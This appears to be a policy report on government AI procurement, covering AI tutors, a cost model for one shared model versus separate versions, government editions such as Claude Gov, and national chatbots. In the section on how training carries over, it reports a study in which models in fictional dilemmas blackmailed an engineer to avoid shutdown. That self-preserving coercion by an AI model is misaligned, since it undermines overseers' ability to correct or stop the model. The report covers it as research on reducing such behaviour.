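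Ordinary chatbots can also help students learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and let half the groups use any AI tool they liked. Those with AI access scored 0.28 SD higher on a test taken without AI, and 0.21 SD higher a week later. Most of the AI users asked for explanations. About 9 percent mainly had the AI write for them, and their advantage faded. Students chose how to use the tool, so the two kinds of user may already have differed. Still, the result suggests that a motivated student can get good teaching from a standard model by asking, and that a teaching requirement matters most for students who would not ask.

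An AI tutor made for a course is not necessarily better. An October 2026 university trial by Jing Liu and colleagues, listed in the SCALE Initiative's *Impact* (2026), a Stanford catalog of education studies, compared sections of the same course. Access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations and cut activity in the course's online system by 0.90 standard deviations.

The University of Tartu, Stanford and OpenAI are running a large randomized trial of Estonia's app, with results due in late 2026. If the results are good, other ministries will have much better grounds than they do now for demanding teaching behavior.

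### The night before the exam

Suppose that late on the night before a chemistry exam, a 16-year-old pastes a question from last year's exam into an AI tutor and asks for the answer. Ordinary ChatGPT would solve it. In study mode, ChatGPT would probably ask what she already knows, though she could switch the mode off. The Estonian app might ask whether she is short of time, and then ask about the chemistry.

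Under England's standards, a student should get hints first and the full solution only after a genuine attempt. Typing "I don't know" probably doesn't count as an attempt. But revising for an exam looks very much like "the review of prior knowledge", so a supplier could reasonably let a student who is revising see the solution sooner. The model can't tell an old exam paper from homework due tomorrow, though, and the student has every reason to say it is an old exam paper.

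Other parts of the standards could also cause problems for a student working late. If she reaches the product's hard time limit, the standards say it should lock her out until a teacher resets it, and a teacher is unlikely to do that before morning. The department also lists "night-time usage spikes" among the signs of distress that a product should detect, so a school's safeguarding lead might get alerts about many students the night before a major exam.

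If a student has an exam coming up and several topics left to cover, an AI tutor that just gives her the answer to a problem is of little use, because she can't take the tutor into the exam. But twenty minutes of Socratic questions about that one problem may not be the best use of her time either. A good human tutor would probably show her a short worked solution and then give her a similar problem to try. A buyer who graded the model only on how often it withheld solutions would mark it down for doing the same.

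If the tutor frustrates her, she can open an ordinary chatbot on her phone and have the answer in seconds. Visak asked why anyone with a device that answers everything would choose a model that "asks you annoying questions", according to ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation*. The school's terms on age and data do not apply to the ordinary chatbot, so if the tutor is too strict about teaching, she could lose those protections too.

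## How one buyer's requirement reaches other users

A school that buys a strict AI tutor doesn't affect the ordinary chatbot on a pupil's phone unless the developer changes both products. The law firm Pillsbury predicted in May 2026 that California's new terms for AI vendors would probably have a wider effect, influencing companies' AI policies nationally or even globally. Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-5-26* (State of California, 2026), which started work on those terms, calls procurement "one of the most powerful tools available to governments to shape market behavior".

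### The argument that requirements spread

One buyer's requirement reaches other users, the argument goes, because training a frontier model is so expensive that a developer trains one and sells it to everyone. When a large buyer demands a change, the developer makes it in that shared model, which changes the default answers for people who have never dealt with the buyer.

Carmakers have similarly built cars to California's emissions standards and sold them in other states. The legal scholar Anu Bradford described a "Brussels effect", in which companies apply European rules worldwide. Two of her conditions for this effect are that companies can't avoid the rules without giving up the market, and that making different products for different places is impractical.

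Purchasing requirements meet the first condition less well than laws do. A developer that rejects a government's contract terms can still sell to everyone else in the country, as Anthropic has done since it refused the Pentagon's terms. Whether AI models meet the second condition depends on how much a separate version costs.

Few buyers' requirements call for repeating the expensive first training run on large text collections. Post-training costs much less. In February 2026, The Decoder's *OpenAI's UAE deal with G42 shows AI models are cultural products* reported that OpenAI was fine-tuning a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates (UAE) instead of retraining it, to save money. The larger expense may be upkeep, because the developer has to repeat the post-training and tests for every new model and may also need separate servers.

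Most customers share a few general models, but OpenAI and Anthropic already sell special versions for security work, biology or government.

The argument also depends on the buyer's size. No government agency is a major source of revenue for the largest developers. A government can gain more influence by threatening to exclude a developer, which may drive away other customers too. But a developer that gives in can still choose between changing the shared model and making a separate one.

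Company policies probably spread more easily than model behavior. Pillsbury's prediction was about policies, and California plans to have sellers "attest to and explain their policies and safeguards". A developer that writes a policy against child sexual abuse material for California is very unlikely to apply it only there, because a separate policy for other customers would save no money and would look terrible. A change in how a model discusses politics probably spreads less easily, since some customers may dislike it.

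### One version or two, with invented numbers

Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year from its general model, after running costs. A federal agency offers a contract worth $60 million a year if the developer changes the model's behavior. Training and testing the change costs $5 million a year, because the developer has to repeat the work for each new model. Keeping the change in a separate version costs another $20 million a year for extra tests, servers and staff.

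If the developer puts the change into the shared model, it saves the $20 million but may lose customers who dislike the change. Let *d* be the share of other revenue that the change drives away, *R* the other revenue, and *S* the extra cost of a separate version. One model is cheaper when

*dR* < *S*

and two are cheaper when *dR* is larger than *S*. With these numbers, the dividing line is $20 million out of $10 billion, or 0.2 percent of other revenue.

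The next table gives the yearly cost of each option for three kinds of change. The last two rows replace training with a system prompt that costs $200,000 a year to write and test. In one, the prompt always satisfies the agency, and in the other, there is a 30 percent chance that it doesn't and the agency cancels, which adds an expected loss of $18 million.

| Option | Others barely notice (0.05% of revenue lost) | Others dislike it (0.5% lost) | Others like it (0.1% gained) |
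|---|---|---|---|
| Change the shared model | $10 million | $55 million | Gain of $5 million |
| Build a separate version | $25 million | $25 million | $25 million |
| Use a prompt that always works | $0.2 million | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Use a prompt with a 30% risk of failure | $18.2 million | $18.2 million | $18.2 million |

If the developer can't use system prompts, it builds one model in the first and third cases and two in the second. If a system prompt works reliably, it costs less than any training in the first two cases, so the buyer's requirement doesn't reach other users. In the third case, other customers like the change, so the developer still trains it into the shared model. The developer would have profited from making that change without the contract, though the contract might bring it forward by a few months.

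If a prompt is unreliable, the original argument still partly holds. In the first case, the developer is better off spending $10 million to train the change into the shared model than risking the contract. A requirement is therefore most likely to spread when a prompt can't meet it reliably and other customers would welcome it or hardly notice it. A duty to acknowledge uncertainty might meet both conditions, but a demand for a particular political slant probably doesn't.

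The size of the contract does not appear in the comparison between one model and two. It matters to a different decision, whether to accept the contract at all. The developer should accept if the contract's value *V* exceeds the training cost *T* plus the cheaper of the other two amounts:

*V* > *T* + min(*dR*, *S*)

A bigger buyer is thus more likely to get the change it wants, but in this model its size doesn't make the change more likely to reach other users. Twenty agencies that want the same change can also share one separate version.

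A developer with a large general business, such as Anthropic, has more reason to make a separate version for one buyer, because losing even a small share of its other customers would be expensive. If the developer's other revenue were $40 billion, losing 0.05 percent of it would cost $20 million, as much as a separate version.

Because system prompts are cheap, they help small buyers most. In the first two cases, a state agency with a $1 million contract could not persuade the developer to do any training, but it could get a system prompt. Even with a 30 percent risk of failure, the prompt would be worth writing because its expected cost would be only half a million dollars.

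The model leaves out some practical problems. No developer knows *d* before it releases a change. Each extra version also takes up safety staff's attention, and a version made for one government could put off customers, especially if they learned about it from news reports.

### What differs in the government editions

Claude Gov is the clearest public example of a separate version. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* describes "a custom set" of models that the company built from government customers' feedback. According to Anthropic, the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information", understand intelligence and defense documents better, and are more proficient in languages that matter to national security. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reported that the models can operate in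 top secret environments.

The lower refusal rate shows why a developer might prefer two versions here. A document marked secret may well be a leak when a member of the public pastes it in, so a developer has some reason to make a general model cautious, but intelligence analysts handle such documents routinely. Anthropic could have made every Claude model less cautious, but that might have worried its other customers. Customers who do classified work also need their own servers whatever model they use, so part of the cost of a separate version was unavoidable.

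Anthropic has not published how often Claude Gov refuses or exactly how it lowered the rate. Its description of the models as custom-built suggests additional training, though a different system prompt could account for some of the reduction. Outsiders can't check, because only people who work in classified environments have access to the models.

Anthropic's published *Claude's Constitution* may not settle the matter either. It covers "mainline, general-access Claude models", and Anthropic acknowledges that some models for specialized uses "don't fully fit this constitution". Anthropic doesn't name them in that passage, so Claude Gov may or may not be among them. The company says it will keep evaluating how specialized models can meet the document's core objectives. Members of the public therefore can't be sure that the published alignment target for the Claude they use also describes the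 one their government uses.

The other three developers' government editions differed mainly in hosting and security when they launched:

| Edition | Hosting and access | The model itself |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Classified environments | Custom models that refuse less with classified material |
| ChatGPT Gov (January 2025) | An agency's own space in Microsoft's Azure cloud | The same GPT models that businesses used |
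| Gemini for Government (August 2025) | Google's cloud, with federal security approval | Google's existing models; no separate training announced |
| Grok for Government (July 2025) | Federal purchasing channels | xAI's commercial models, with custom ones offered to some customers |

ChatGPT Gov let officials keep their conversations within a cloud they controlled, which can matter a great deal to an agency. The model's politics and refusals were no different, so one can't infer much about a product's behavior from the "Gov" in its name.

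Two of these developers have also offered models closer to Claude Gov. OpenAI's government program, set up in June 2025, included custom models for national security on a limited basis. xAI made a similar offer for national security and some scientific work. Neither company published how such models would differ from its commercial ones.

The public evidence thus suggests that developers tend to build separate versions rather than change everyone's model, at least when most customers don't share the requirement. OpenAI also did this with its security models, training a more compliant model for approved organizations while its general model kept refusing. But separate versions are easier to find in the public record because developers name and announce them, while a change to everyone's model for one buyer can pass as a routine update.

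### How training carries over from one situation to another

Training a model to meet a buyer's requirement can also change how the model handles subjects the requirement doesn't cover. If a developer trains a model to be even-handed about ballot measures, the model might become more even-handed about vaccines or divorce, or it might not change outside elections. Anthropic has published evidence of both outcomes, but for ethical conduct rather than politics.

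*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) mostly studied two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The main test put the AI in fictional dilemmas where it could do something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22 percent of cases across three such scenarios.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving well in situations that closely resembled the test. The rate fell only to 15 percent. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and with more examples it fell to about 1 percent.

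Next they tried training on conversations quite different from the test, in which a user asked for advice about an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave a thoughtful answer in line with Claude's constitution. This matched the best earlier result with about one twenty-eighth as much text. It also gave the best overall results on a broader audit of the model's conduct, while training on test-like cases had not reduced misbehavior in such audits.

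In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution, together with fiction about AIs that behave well, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories had nothing to do with blackmail.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases like the blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods. A buyer who checked only the blackmail score would have missed this difference.

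Seven months later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, sounded less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This suggests that the broad successes reported in May are not yet routine, though it is consistent with the May results, which also included a narrow failure. Kutasov and colleagues also warned that they don't fully understand why their methods work and that other developers might get different results.

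A developer that has to pass a federal neutrality test could train its model on hundreds of similar questions or teach it why even-handedness matters. The first approach may produce a good score and change little else, so other users would hardly notice, but the agency might not get the neutral model it wanted. The second could satisfy the agency better but is more likely to change answers on other subjects. In the cost model, that makes *d* harder to predict and a separate version more attractive.

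Two developers could also use the same training examples and get different models. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a specification of desired behavior before training them on the usual examples of good answers. Models trained on identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents described. Identical contract terms therefore don't guarantee identical behavior, even if both sellers use the same examples.

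An agency or company that renames its assistant may also change how it behaves. In the fictional dilemmas, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model partly stopped acting as the character that Anthropic had trained. Newer models may not do this, and the work of a benefits office is unlike a blackmail scenario, but a buyer that plans to call its assistant "Benny" should still test it under that name.

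Developers have strong reasons to want the behavior they train into a model to carry over broadly to other situations. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI start from the premise that alignment has to extend beyond the tasks and domains a model saw in training. As developers get better at achieving this, they will have to check more carefully what else changes when they train a model for one customer.

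### Buyers who want opposite things

The cost model included only one buyer with one demand. Suppose a second government, also worth $60 million a year, would leave if the developer made the federal agency's requested change to the shared model. Even if nobody else notices, the change now costs $65 million ($5 million for training and $60 million in lost business), while a separate version still costs $25 million. When large buyers disagree, developers therefore tend to keep their demands out of the default model.

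A developer with many such buyers would not want to maintain dozens of versions. It could instead train one model to follow each customer's settings well. All users would then get a model that is better at following instructions, without being subject to another customer's instructions. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules for operators already allow a good deal of this customization.

#### Washington and Sacramento

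California's order of March 30, 2026, concerns sellers' policies more than their models' answers. It gave two state departments until July 28 to recommend new certifications for companies that want state contracts. Sellers would explain how they guard against illegal content, "models that display harmful bias", and violations of civil rights and liberties, including free speech and protection from unlawful surveillance. The state does not appear to have published the recommendations, so it is unclear what sellers would have to prove.

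Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) notes that the order applies to vendors nationwide that want to sell to California agencies, although it doesn't have the force of law. The order also doesn't direct agencies to reconsider existing contracts.

Cleary Gottlieb's *California Issues Executive Order on Procurement* (2026) identifies where the state's certifications might conflict with federal policy. The two governments largely agree on illegal content, but less so on bias. In an executive order of December 11, 2025, President Trump criticized a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination because it might force models to "produce false results" to avoid treating protected groups differently. The law firm warns that a company might struggle to certify safeguards against bias in California without inviting federal scrutiny for "ideological bias".

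Whether one model could satisfy both governments depends on what California means by harmful bias. Suppose a state agency and a federal agency use the same model to summarize job applications. The developer checks whether a summary changes when only the applicant's name changes, and trains the model until it doesn't. Both agencies should accept this, since the model treats identical facts alike. If California expected the model to recommend equal proportions of each group, a federal official could object that the developer had encoded an ideological judgment. California's order does not require equal proportions. Cleary Gottlieb observes that it covers governance and safeguards and does not mandate particular outputs.

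The two governments disagree more openly about suppliers. In *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026), the California Governor's Office accused the Trump administration of trying to make companies violate their users' privacy and civil rights. The executive order requires the state's chief information security officer to review "any new designations" of companies as federal supply chain risks. If the officer finds a designation improper, state departments will get guidance that lets them keep buying from the company.

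The designations of Anthropic came a few weeks before the order, so it is unclear whether they count as new, though the officer may also review other federal purchasing changes. Either way, the provision slightly weakens federal pressure on a developer, because it could still sell to California if the federal government excluded it. Those sales would not make up for losing a large federal market, since state contracts are usually much smaller.

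The California order also directed state officials to propose ways to avoid contracting with companies that a court has found to have unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. A developer that supported a federal surveillance program under an "any lawful use" contract could therefore lose state business if a court later made such a finding against it, but not merely because the program was unpopular in California.

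Newsom's next AI order, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), added no purchasing rules. He asked officials to study measures such as independent inspectors inside AI laboratories and a verified "kill switch" for frontier models. If those measures became law, they would apply even to large developers that sell nothing to the state, whereas a developer can avoid a contract term by giving up the customer.

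#### The European Union's model clauses

Public buyers in the European Union can use voluntary model contract clauses for AI, which a group working with the European Commission updated in March 2025. The full version is for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, and a lighter version is for other systems. The clauses largely turn the act's requirements into duties the supplier owes the buyer, in areas such as risk management, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

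The full version also requires suppliers to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination. If a supplier responded by altering accurate answers, this could cause the same dispute with Washington as California's certifications. But a supplier can meet most of the other duties with better records and well-designed surrounding software, so a city in Spain and a US agency could buy the same model with different paperwork.

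#### National versions of chatbots

No single set of defaults could satisfy both the US neutrality requirement and what the UAE reportedly wants. In February 2026, Semafor's *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* described plans for a fine-tuned ChatGPT that would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might have content restrictions. OpenAI officials told Semafor that the version was for government use. A person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would express a political line consistent with the monarchy's. OpenAI's partner, G42, is an AI group chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, who is the president's brother.

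The details were still under discussion, and one person's account of the UAE's hopes does not prove that OpenAI agreed to them. If OpenAI did agree, the UAE's version would be the opposite of a "nonpartisan" tool. OpenAI chose to fine-tune a separate version, as the cost model predicts when a demand would offend most other customers.

OpenAI also planned to keep offering the global version of ChatGPT in the UAE, adapted where Emirati law prohibits content. According to The Decoder, it would notify users when content violated local rules. An Emirati who asked about a forbidden subject would then at least know that something was missing. If the government version's preferred political line came from training and its answers sounded confident, its users might not know this.

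Amrani (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, wondered why the UAE did not rely on the language models it had developed, even if they were less advanced. Those models would give the government control over every layer, including the training data. Officials most likely want the best available model and will accept less control to get it. That gives OpenAI some power to refuse particular demands.

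Chinese models are a better example of a government's requirements reaching users elsewhere, although the cause is regulation, not purchasing. Since 2023, China has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". When the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, people in other countries found that it avoided subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, even when they ran it on their own computers. At least part of the avoidance was therefore in the model itself rather than in a filter on DeepSeek's website.

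The American company Perplexity then retrained R1 to answer such questions and released its own version. It could do this because the weights were public, whereas customers of a closed model have to ask the developer to make such a change.

### Why federal agencies ask about other governments' rules

In memorandum M-26-04, OMB says agencies may, but need not, ask sellers what they changed in a model because of "any regulation from a government other than the U.S. Federal Government". The phrase covers US states such as Colorado as well as foreign countries such as China.

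The only reason OMB gives is that the extra questions should focus on actions "directly relevant to the Principles", meaning truth-seeking and neutrality. The best explanation for this question is that a federal agency buying a developer's shared model also gets any changes made to satisfy another government. A model that avoids discussing Tiananmen Square would fail the truth-seeking principle, whichever government wanted the omission.

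The question probably also concerns state laws. OMB issued M-26-04 on December 11, 2025, the same day Trump signed the order criticizing Colorado's law. That order directed the Secretary of Commerce to identify "onerous" state AI laws, including those that "require AI models to alter their truthful outputs", and sellers' answers to the question could supply examples of such laws.

A seller might therefore hesitate to answer fully. If it reports that it adjusted a hiring tool to meet a state's anti-discrimination law, a federal official could treat the adjustment as evidence of ideological bias. Omitting the adjustment is a legal risk if the agency has made the disclosure material to payment. The safest course may be to create a separate configuration for the state's users, which the seller can describe but does not supply to the federal agency.

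The wording also leaves a large gap, because OMB's question covers changes that a developer makes to comply with a "regulation", and a contract with a foreign government is not obviously a regulation. California's certifications are not obviously regulations either, since they would be conditions for a sale. A developer that changed its main model to win a foreign government's business, with no law requiring the change, could argue that it had nothing to disclose.
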